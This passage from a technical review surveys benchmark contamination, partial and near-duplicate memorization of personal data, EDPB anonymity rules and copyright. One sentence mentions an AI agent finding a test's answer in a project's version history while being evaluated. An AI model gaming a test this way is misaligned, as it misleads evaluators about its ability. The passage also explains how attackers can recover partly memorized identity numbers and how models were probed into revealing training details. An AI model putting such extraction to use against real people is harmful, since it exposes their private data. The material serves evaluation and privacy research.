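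The search also produces false positives. Two unrelated algebra questions in the MMLU exam have the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True", and the options alone are long enough to trigger a ten-word match.

### What reworded questions can do to a score

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until a search for shared text no longer matched them to the originals. They then trained models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals, using CodeLlama models for the programming benchmark HumanEval and Llama 2 models for the other two.

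| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 billion | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 13 billion | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 7 billion | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | 13 billion | 36.0% | 81.1% |

For the MMLU scores in the table, the researchers reworded only the questions. When they also reworded the answer options, the two models scored 82.0% and 85.9%.

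The experiment shows how much reworded test questions can inflate a score, but not how much they usually do, because the models trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times with no other text mixed in. In ordinary training, a few reworded questions are scattered among billions of other documents. In the *Hubble* experiments, which were closer to those conditions, models trained on reworded MMLU questions did no better than chance on the originals.

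### A language model as judge

Yang and colleagues proposed a search that compares meaning:

1. For each test question, use embeddings to find the k most similar training examples.
2. Show each pair to a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and ask whether the training example is a version of the test question.
3. Record the pairs that the model confirms.

Detecting reworded questions with embeddings alone requires a similarity cut-off, and no single cut-off works for every subject. In MMLU, a cut-off of 0.8 works fairly well for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 wrongly flags many algebra questions. If a judge makes the final decision, the embeddings only have to produce a shortlist.

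The researchers tested the methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs per test. The table gives the range of F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embeddings and a judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

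However, random pairs of questions are easy to tell apart. In a real search, the judge gets only the closest matches, so it probably makes more mistakes than these scores suggest.

The judge found versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a four-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a public collection of code. It also found versions of 769 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, in a training set called MathInstruct. Some matches are probably coincidences. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The judge matched it to an exercise in CodeAlpaca, a set of tasks written by an OpenAI model. Any programming teacher might set that exercise, so the match doesn't show that anyone copied the benchmark, but it still counts as contamination because a test question was in the training data.

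Developers now use similar methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes how the developers searched the post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. They used two similarity measures to shortlist pairs of training examples and benchmark questions, and a language model judged each pair. They removed 20,671 examples (about 0.09% of the data), which matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the benchmarks. Those questions made up 6.0% of all the benchmark questions.

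A rough calculation shows how much such matches could matter. If a share c of the questions is contaminated and the model would otherwise answer a share a of those correctly, perfect recall raises the score by

c × (1 − a)

With c = 0.06 and a = 0.7, the gain is 1.8 percentage points. But the 6.0% is an average, so the gain could be much larger on a benchmark with many matches. The formula also leaves out any improvement on other questions that results from the matched examples.

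*IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of small models, searches their pretraining data for runs of five words shared with test questions, giving rare words more weight. It uses embeddings only on the much smaller fine-tuning set, so the search could have missed a thoroughly reworded question in the pretraining data.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses the web as a substitute, assuming that at least one model has probably trained on any question that is online. Its method, a web search with results judged by a language model, was significantly more accurate than searching public training datasets for exact copies of the questions.

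For programming benchmarks, testers could also run the training code and the reference solution on the same inputs, as Meeus and colleagues did to detect functional memorization.

### Contamination through translation

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated three benchmarks into seven languages, trained two multilingual models on the translations, and tested the models in English. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version and to 79.2% after training on the French one. The German version added only 1.4 points and the Japanese version 2.3. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%, depending on the language.

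Detectors that look for memorized wording mostly failed. One of them gives the model a question and checks whether it produces the answer options. On MMLU, Llama 3 scored 73.3% on this check after training on the English benchmark, but between 2.3% and 4.8% after training on a translation, which is below the clean model's 10.0%.

Yao and colleagues devised a test called choice confusion, which replaces the wrong options for each question with correct answers to other questions. For example, the options for a question about the capital of Australia might become Canberra, 1789, photosynthesis and Mozart. This makes the question easier for anyone who understands it, but a model that has only memorized which options are correct will recognize all four and have trouble choosing between them.

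Clean Llama 3's score rose from 63.8% to 90.1% on the modified MMLU. The score of the version trained on French questions fell from 79.2% to 36.5%, and that of the version trained on the English questions fell from 98.0% to 81.0%. The test was weaker on MathQA, where most options are numbers. It also failed to detect contamination in a model trained on German versions of science questions, whose score rose slightly more than the clean model's.

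The researchers also applied the test to public models and reported possible contamination in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, because its MMLU score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%. But guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so a model that cannot answer questions in this format would produce the same result. The small gain is therefore poor evidence that Phi-2 had trained on MMLU questions.

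A more recent study, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), found that four open models trained on increasing amounts of benchmark material in Arabic all improved on MMLU in English. Both studies deliberately trained models on test questions, so they show that translation can hide contamination, but not how often translated tests occur in real training data.

### Signals inside the model

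He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MemLens*, looked for contamination inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state of any layer into a provisional guess at the next token. For mathematics problems, MemLens records how likely each digit is at each layer when the model is about to write its answer. It also computes the entropy,

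H = − Σ p(d) log p(d), summed over the digits 0 to 9

which is 0 if the layer is certain of one digit and about 2.3 if all ten are equally likely. A small neural network then learns to distinguish memorized problems from new ones. On memorized problems, a single digit tends to dominate in early layers, as if the model had skipped the calculation.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The researchers changed the problems at test time, not in the training data. For comparison, the last column shows how many memorized problems a simpler test flagged by checking whether the model answered correctly.

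| Version of the problem | Memorized problems flagged by MemLens | New problems wrongly flagged by MemLens | Memorized problems flagged by the answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Reworded | 63.1% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| Translated into French | 20.0% | 1.5% | 12.2% |
| Lightly edited | 60.1% | 1.5% | 15.8% |

The model's 100% accuracy on the "memorized" problems is automatic, because the researchers selected older competition problems that it answered correctly. The "new" problems came from benchmarks released after the model, and it got most of them wrong. MemLens may therefore distinguish problems the model can solve from problems it cannot. An easy problem could also produce early confidence.

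In a further experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a set of new problems and compared results on those problems before and after. The share that MemLens flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. This is better evidence, but the share the model answered correctly also rose, from 17.8% to 78.5%, so the experiment does not fully separate memory from ability. MemLens also labelled 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU as similar to memorized problems. He and colleagues suggest that much of the model's success there may come from recall, but this estimate has the same weakness.

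*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains how such detectors can go wrong. Many studies compare old texts with texts published after training ended, and a program that never uses the model can often tell the two apart by topic and style. Braun argues that the two sets must be exchangeable, as in a matched comparison, and that the detector should read the model's state before the answer appears. Otherwise it may flag a question as memorized when the model is just good at answering it.

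Braun built a stricter detector on these principles and tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. None of its results could be distinguished from chance. One looked significant at first, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the method's correction. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect contamination from a model's internal state.

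### One problem, altered in three ways

A tester without access to the training data or the model's internals can still change the questions. Here is an invented example: *Mara has 12 crates of mussels with 30 in each. She sells 5 crates and packs the remaining mussels into bags of 15. How many bags does she fill?* The answer is (12 − 5) × 30 / 15 = 14.

| Change | Altered problem | Answer | Possible reasons for a drop |
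|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Tomas has 12 boxes of pencils with 30 in each. He sells 5 boxes and packs the remaining pencils into bags of 15. How many bags does he fill? | 14 | Reliance on the original wording |
| New numbers | Mara has 18 crates of mussels with 40 in each. She sells 7 crates and packs the remaining mussels into bags of 20. How many bags does she fill? | 22 | A memorized answer, or trouble with larger numbers |
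| New structure | Mara has 12 crates of mussels with 30 in each. She sells some crates and packs the remaining mussels into bags of 15. She fills as many bags as the number of crates she sold. How many crates did she sell? | 8 | A memorized method, or a harder problem |

Changing only the names in a test question leaves its difficulty almost unchanged, so a drop in accuracy is fairly good evidence that the model depends on the wording. But a model that has memorized the answer could still pass. Changing the numbers would reveal this, because the memorized answer would no longer be correct. Restructuring the question so that it requires an equation makes it harder for anyone, so a drop in accuracy could reflect the added difficulty rather than memorization.

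Wrong answers can give more evidence of memorization than the score does. If a model answers 14 to the problem with the new structure, it has probably recalled the original, because the altered text no longer mentions the five crates.

### Results on altered and new questions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range for the new versions. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. Adding an irrelevant clause that seemed relevant lowered scores by up to 65%. They suggested contamination as one explanation for the gap between the original and new versions, and also hypothesized that the models could not reason logically.

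*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a newly commissioned set of problems written to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

Statistical checks have since weakened the conclusions from GSM-Symbolic. The original set has only 100 problems, so the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

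They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which they measured by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. The mussel problem scores log 12 + log 30 + log 5 + log 15 = 4.4, and its version with new numbers scores 5.0, although the new numbers don't look harder. After the researchers corrected for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was patterns learned from training data. They tested no models above 30 billion parameters and none of the latest generation.

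*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems. The stronger models it tested mostly handled rewording and format changes. Only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, performed far worse when the problems included distracting information.

### When the new questions are harder

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained PhD students altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. One version changed details but could still be solved by the original method. The other looked almost the same as the original but needed a different method.

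| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did not score lower when only the details of the problems changed. It scored 16 points lower on problems that required a new method, but this is weak evidence of contamination because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems harder. Without scores from people or from a model known to be uncontaminated, we can't tell how large a drop the added difficulty alone would cause.

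The individual errors are more informative. In one problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen to speak, and the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. The altered version also requires the second speaker to sit between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered version in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes came from treating it as the original problem. Such an error can come from a memorized question or from an overused method, and Huang and colleagues count both as memorization.

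MetaMath-13B shows a more convincing pattern. MATH is split into training problems, which developers may use, and test problems. The model solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of the versions with new details. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the altered versions. If the altered problems were simply harder, scores should have fallen on both sets.

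*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave four open models contamination scores of 26% to 71% on MATH, against about 15% for the reference model, Pythia-1.4B. The gap is consistent with memorization, but the reference model is smaller and presumably worse at mathematics, which could also explain it. The score fell to 0.0% on a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. The researchers take this as proof that the original score came from memorized text, but redefining the operators also changes the solution, so a model that could predict an ordinary solution without having seen it would fail too.

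*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that six models had memorized the vast majority of 513 MMLU questions. Its test hid a wrong option from each question and asked the model to supply it. The test flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, far above the study's random baselines. But random guessing is too weak a baseline, because anyone shown "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False" can supply the missing option. Running the test on newly written questions of the same type would show how often capable models guess correctly.

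### The case against SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before it was repaired, and automated tests check the model's fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, and recommended that others do the same.

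Faulty tests were part of the reason. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. If all 82 were impossible, a model that had not memorized the answers could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

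The other reason was contamination. OpenAI noticed it when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and approximately which version of the software introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem, trying different prompts to get them to reveal details:

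- GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added in one repair after seeing a short piece of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and returned details of the description and the repair, including a new pattern for checking usernames.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the problems or their solutions, because nobody could guess a comment's wording, or a problem's content from its number. The models may have learned them from the repaired code and its release notes, which are also public, rather than from the benchmark itself.

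In the announcement, OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not report how much more likely, how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, or how many points recall added to each score. The evidence is therefore a reason to distrust small differences between high scores, but not to subtract a fixed number of points from every model. Epoch AI, an independent research organization, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.

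OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probing found some contamination there too, but fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### Accusing a model and clearing it

A score drop supports an accusation of contamination only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. A tester can estimate any remaining difference by giving both sets to people, or to a reference model that has not trained on the benchmark:

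excess drop = (old score − new score of the suspect) − (old score − new score of the reference)

Suppose a suspect model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when the questions are reworded, while people's accuracy falls from 85% to 78%. The model's drop is 3 points larger, and with 100 questions in each set, sampling error alone could produce that difference. Even a large difference cannot show whether the model saw the test questions, trained on similar ones or depends on a familiar format. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls a drop beyond chance variation "evidence, not proof".

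A model whose score doesn't drop on the altered questions may still be contaminated. It may have memorized the method along with the question, or it may be strong enough to solve the altered version even though it has seen the original.

An exact-match search that finds nothing supports only the claim that the searched data contain no copies sharing a run of the chosen length with the test questions. It doesn't show whether the data contain rewordings, since the ten-word search found none of the 300 that Yang and colleagues planted in their English tests. Developers who want to claim more can add reworded and translated questions to their data and report how many the search finds. If it finds 90 of 100, it probably misses about a tenth of similar rewordings, though rewordings from other sources could be harder to find.

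| Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on matched new questions | The old score probably overstates ability on that kind of question | The developer trained on the test |
| Lower score on harder questions | The model has limits | The old score came from memory |
| Recall of details missing from the prompt | The model trained on the question or its source | A particular number of extra points |
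| No shared runs of words | No long exact copies in the searched data | No contamination |

Angulo and colleagues list five ways in which an answer can reach a model. The training data may contain the question, the document it was based on, a later report of the outcome it asks about, or many questions built on the same pattern. An AI agent may also find the answer while taking the test, for example in a project's version history. Keeping the test private blocks only the first of these. Two coders examined 41 model releases and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five, although the coders often disagreed on the details.

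## Personal data, partial recall and near-duplicates

A model can disclose personal data without repeating its training text word for word. Suppose a clinic's notes contain the sentence "Nora Farrow has had epilepsy since childhood", and a model trained on the notes writes that Ms Farrow's seizures began when she was a girl. The exact-match test finds nothing, although the model has revealed her diagnosis.

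An identity number with one wrong digit isn't safe either. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, but someone who suspects a single error has only 9 × 9 = 81 alternatives to check. A check digit shortens the search further. Under the rule used for payment cards, only one replacement digit at each position makes the number valid again, which leaves nine candidates.

### Counting the corrections

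Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, propose a measure of how close a model comes to full recall. They split a training text into a prefix p and a suffix of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, and feed the model the real text one token at a time. At each position in the suffix, they check whether the training token is the model's top choice. The number of positions where it isn't is k:

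k = Σ 1[sₜ ≠ top choice after p, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁], summed over t = 1 to n

They call this k/n-correction because k is the number of tokens someone would have to correct for greedy decoding to produce the whole suffix. When k is 0, the text passes the exact-match test.

Their example is the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", with each digit as one token.

| Prompt | Model's output | Wrong digits | Corrections needed |
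|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's ID is | 000 000 000 | 9 of 9 | 2 |
| Alice's ID is 1 | 23 456 666 | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| Alice's ID is 123 456 | 666 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Alice's ID is 123 456 7 | 89 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The model is two corrections away from the full number in the top row, although its output looks like a complete failure. If someone changes the first 0 to a 1, the model continues correctly as far as the 6. If they then change the next wrong digit to a 7, it completes the number. The exact-match test would report a leak only for the prompt in the bottom row, which already contains seven of the nine digits.

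If a model reproduces a nine-digit number with exactly two digits wrong, there are only 2,916 candidates for the correct number instead of a billion, because there are 36 ways to choose the two wrong positions and 81 ways to replace the digits in them. An attacker would still need some way to recognize the right one.

### How much text is partly memorized?

Chen and Shokri computed k for the last ten tokens of 7,000 texts from The Pile, 1,000 from each of seven sources. Pythia-6.9B ranked all ten training tokens first in 10.5% of the texts. Chen and Shokri call the other 89.5% partially memorized. In 18.7% of the texts, k was 1 or 2.

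The 89.5% covers every text that the model did not complete exactly, including a few where it got all ten tokens wrong, so it is not a memorization rate. On average, the model got about six of the ten tokens right, but a language model predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. Chen and Shokri did not report k for comparable unseen texts, so it is unclear how much of the partial recall comes from training on these texts. Even a k of 0 is weak evidence of memorization, since models also complete some unseen ten-token endings exactly.

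The lack of a control also affects the two trends in the results. The average k fell steadily as the Pythia models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It was also lower for structured text, around 3 for code and mathematics compared with around 5 for the other sources. Pythia-6.9B completed more than 40% of the GitHub texts exactly. Larger models do memorize more, but they are also better at predicting new text. Code is full of closing brackets and standard phrases that a model can guess. Running the same measurement on new code and new prose would show how much of each trend is memorization.

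The measure is more useful for a single text that is missing details nobody could guess, such as an identity number. Chen and Shokri showed that an attacker can sometimes recover partly memorized texts in full, though seldom when more than one token needs correcting. None of their test texts contained sensitive data, so their results don't show how many people such recovery could affect.

### Near-duplicates add up

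Models reproduce a passage more often if it occurs many times in their training data, so developers try to remove repeated text. But personal details often recur in slightly different surroundings. One person's address may appear in forty emails, each with its own date and greeting. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-duplicates contribute to memorization. Their experiment works as follows:

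1. Have Llama 2 7B write 200 passages of 100 tokens each. Researchers call planted passages like these canaries.
2. Flip a coin for each canary. On heads, insert it into a book along with nine altered copies. On tails, leave it out.
3. Train an existing model further on the resulting collection of 100 public-domain books, going through the text once.
4. Score each canary by how well the model predicts it compared with Llama 2 7B. Then compute the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen canary from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one that the researchers left out. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.
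5. Repeat the training with one to ten exact copies of each canary instead. Find the number of exact copies, ν, that gives the same AUC as the altered ones.

The value of one near-duplicate, measured in exact copies, is then

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

The formula subtracts 1 because every included canary also appears once unchanged. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers replaced ten of the 100 tokens in each altered copy. The AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65, so two such near-duplicates contribute more than one exact copy.

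As in *Hubble*, the random choice of texts provides a control, which Chen and Shokri's figures lack.

| Change to each of the nine copies | Value in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| A random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| Ten-token pieces shuffled until half of all token pairs are in the wrong order | 0.44 |

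These figures are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results in the token-replacement tests. Across the four models, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with ten tokens replaced and from 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced.

Shilov and colleagues call this effect mosaic memory because the model puts a passage together from overlapping fragments. To check that the fragments reinforce one another, they scattered the 20-token pieces of each canary separately through the books. This lowered ρ to 0.48, from 0.83 when the pieces stayed in order with one random token between them, so the model had learned how the pieces connect as well as the pieces themselves. The researchers suspect that the model can skip the inserted tokens because its attention mechanism lets it give little weight to irrelevant ones, but they did not test this.

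Every included canary also had one exact copy, so the experiment shows what near-duplicates add to an exact copy, but not whether they are enough on their own to cause memorization. The corrupted newspaper passages from Liu and colleagues suggest that they can be, at least after heavy fine-tuning.

A high AUC also does not mean the model can recite the passage. Shilov and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 2.7B with the first half of each canary and compared its continuation with the second half. The average BLEU score was 0.31 after training on ten exact copies, 0.17 after one exact copy and nine copies with ten tokens replaced, and 0.06 after a single exact copy. Near-duplicates made the model's output more similar to the canary, but the averages stayed far below the 0.75 threshold that Ippolito and colleagues used to identify a copy. The models were small and saw each passage at most ten times,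 so a larger model or more copies could produce closer matches.

### Wording or meaning?

To test whether it matters that an altered copy keeps a passage's meaning, the researchers replaced ten tokens with either words that fitted the context or random words. The fitting words gave a ρ of 0.65, and the random words gave 0.54. Keeping the meaning therefore raised ρ by 0.11, slightly less than the 0.13 by which ρ fell, to 0.52, when they replaced 15 tokens with fitting words instead of ten.

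They then had three language models paraphrase the canaries:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Four-token runs shared with the canary, on average | Value in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Paraphrases contributed more when they shared more wording with the original. A copy with 15 random words in it may hardly make sense, yet it contributed 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. The results barely changed when the canaries were close to nonsense. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models memorize mainly from shared wording and only a little from shared meaning. They caution that the balance may differ in larger models trained from scratch.

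This seems to contradict the results on code, where rewritten copies of functions were associated with semantic near-duplicates, but the two studies measure different things. Shilov and colleagues scored how well a model predicts a canary's original wording, so a model that learned a canary's content from nine paraphrases, but not its wording, would score little better. Meeus and colleagues tested what the generated functions did, regardless of their text.

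In their data, textual matches were associated with textual near-duplicates, as the mosaic study would lead us to expect. A model probably learns a text's wording from near-copies and its facts from varied retellings. The models in *Hubble* seem to have learned facts this way from reworded biographies.

This explanation needs a direct test, especially because OLMo-3-32B is much larger than the models in the mosaic study. Researchers could write canaries that contain invented facts, train a model only on paraphrases of them, and then test it on both the original wording and the facts. If the explanation is right, the mosaic study should not reassure Ms Farrow much. A model could learn her diagnosis from twenty documents that each describe her epilepsy differently, even though they would hardly raise the probability of any one sentence.

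### Deduplication as a privacy safeguard

Developers remove repeated text to make training more efficient and to protect privacy. One common method deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data. Two well-placed changes in a 100-token passage can evade this method, but a copy with as many as five changes still contributed 0.78 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

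Shilov and colleagues looked for near-duplicates left in SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed documents that closely matched others, which cut the original collection by almost half. The researchers picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each, searched 5% of the data for near-duplicates and scaled up the counts. On average, each passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50.

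A near-duplicate within 14 edits contributes at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If contributions keep adding up at this scale, the 4,000 near-duplicates contribute as much as at least 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actual exact copies. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used only ten copies per passage.

Deleting shared runs of 50 tokens would remove many near-duplicates, especially the closest ones. But the researchers estimate that about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each passage would remain, and 6,000 within 30 edits. Deleting runs of 20 tokens would catch more, but it would also remove useful text and leave gaps in documents. Output filters that block short runs of words have the same trade-off.

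These counts show that deduplication leaves a lot of near-identical text behind, but they don't measure how much of it is personal. A passage that occurs 1,000 times is more likely to be a licence or a website's standard text than a medical note. One example the researchers give is Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template. They acknowledge that the privacy risk still needs to be properly measured.

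The Imperial College London news article *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) applies the study to workplaces. In its example, colleagues on a confidential project ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite some slides and draft talking points. Each prompt is different, so deduplication would keep them all, and a model trained on them could memorize the project's details. This is plausible where the prompts share names, figures or whole sentences, but nobody has yet tested it with prompts of this kind. Ntumba also writes that reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, which is true of lightly edited text but not of the paraphrases in the study.

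Near-duplicates also make it harder to remove someone's data from a trained model. Unlearning methods, which try to make the model forget certain texts, usually start from a list of those texts. If the list contains one version of a person's profile and the training data contain 30, the model may keep what it learned from the other 29. Before training, developers can use software to find and delete names, addresses and similar details, but this software makes mistakes and does not recognize confidential information that isn't tied to a name.

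### When does a model count as anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, considered this question at the Irish authority's request.

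Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities have to judge each case. They should accept a claim of anonymity only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, and authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

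The EDPB counts inexact copies as extraction. A model can retain information in a form that differs from the original training data, and the personal data extracted from it may be accurate or inaccurate. Ms Farrow's reworded diagnosis would therefore count, and so, presumably, would an identity number with a wrong digit if it still points to its owner. The board also includes probabilistic extraction. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

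Developers must document their case, and an authority can find them in breach of the GDPR's accountability rule if the evidence is not good enough. The board suggests testing models against several types of attack, including reconstructing training data and inferring whether someone's data were in the training set. It warns that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The amount of testing needed depends on who can use the model, so a public model may need more than one that only a company's employees can use.

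In the opinion, the board tells authorities to apply the latest guidance on anonymization, which it has since redrafted. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) will replace a 2014 opinion once they are final, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The board invited comments until 30 October 2026, according to *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

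The draft treats data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link the data to other data about that person, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about them. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. An inference is meaningful if it could affect the person's rights or interests, depends on the data in question and could not come from general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the inference rests on what most people like, so the statement is not personal data about Connor.

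When nobody can trace how an inference was made, the board suggests comparing data produced from the full records with data produced without any records of the person concerned. If the inference works only with the person's records included, the data relate to that person. When training a model produces the data, this is nearly the same as testing for counterfactual memorization.

The board's comparison leaves out everything about the person, including all forty emails with the same address, whereas counterfactual memorization usually leaves out one document. Near-duplicates therefore cannot make the model seem to have learned less than it has.

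### Could an exact-match test meet the standard?

An exact-match test can show that a model is not anonymous if the model outputs even one private phone number and a control rules out a lucky guess. But passing the test cannot show that a model is anonymous, because the test doesn't detect reworded facts or near matches, and it usually doesn't detect probabilistic extraction. Llama 1 passed even though it reproduced the passage from *The Great Gatsby* about once in seven attempts, and a model could output someone's identity number just as often and still pass.

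The test also estimates an average rate of memorization, whereas the standard protects each individual. Google's test of VaultGemma found no memorization in about a million training samples, but by a common statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. In a training set of 100 billion passages, that would be 300,000 memorized passages, and the low average would not protect the people in them.

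VaultGemma's training method is the stronger evidence against memorization, because differential privacy also covers paraphrases and partial recall, which tests can't check exhaustively. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should look for. But the protection applies to single sequences, so it weakens when information about one person appears in many of them, as with near-duplicates. To protect each person, a developer would have to group that person's data before training, which is difficult when the same person appears under different names across the web.

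A better test could follow the design of *Hubble*. Developers would add records of randomly chosen invented people to the training data, repeating some with small changes and retelling others in different words. They would then query the model in many ways, count near misses as well as exact answers, and compare the results with those for invented people they left out. This test would catch most of what the exact-match test misses, but it would measure the risk only for invented people. The person most at risk may be a real one whose details appear on dozens of similar pages.

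## Copyright and non-verbatim copies

A person's diagnosis is personal data however a model words it. Copyright covers less because it protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts. A model that retold a harbour log in new words could disclose every fact in it without infringing copyright.

Judges have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. If it does, distributing the model may infringe even if no user ever asks for the work. Judges also have to decide whether an output that differs from the original infringes. One answer doesn't determine the other. A developer might block every infringing output from a model whose weights still contain a copy of a novel. A model might also write an infringing retelling of a novel that it can't reproduce word for word.

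### Idea and expression

The US copyright statute does not protect ideas, procedures or methods of operation, and courts treat facts the same way. Protection for expression extends beyond exact wording, since otherwise a copyist could escape liability by swapping synonyms.

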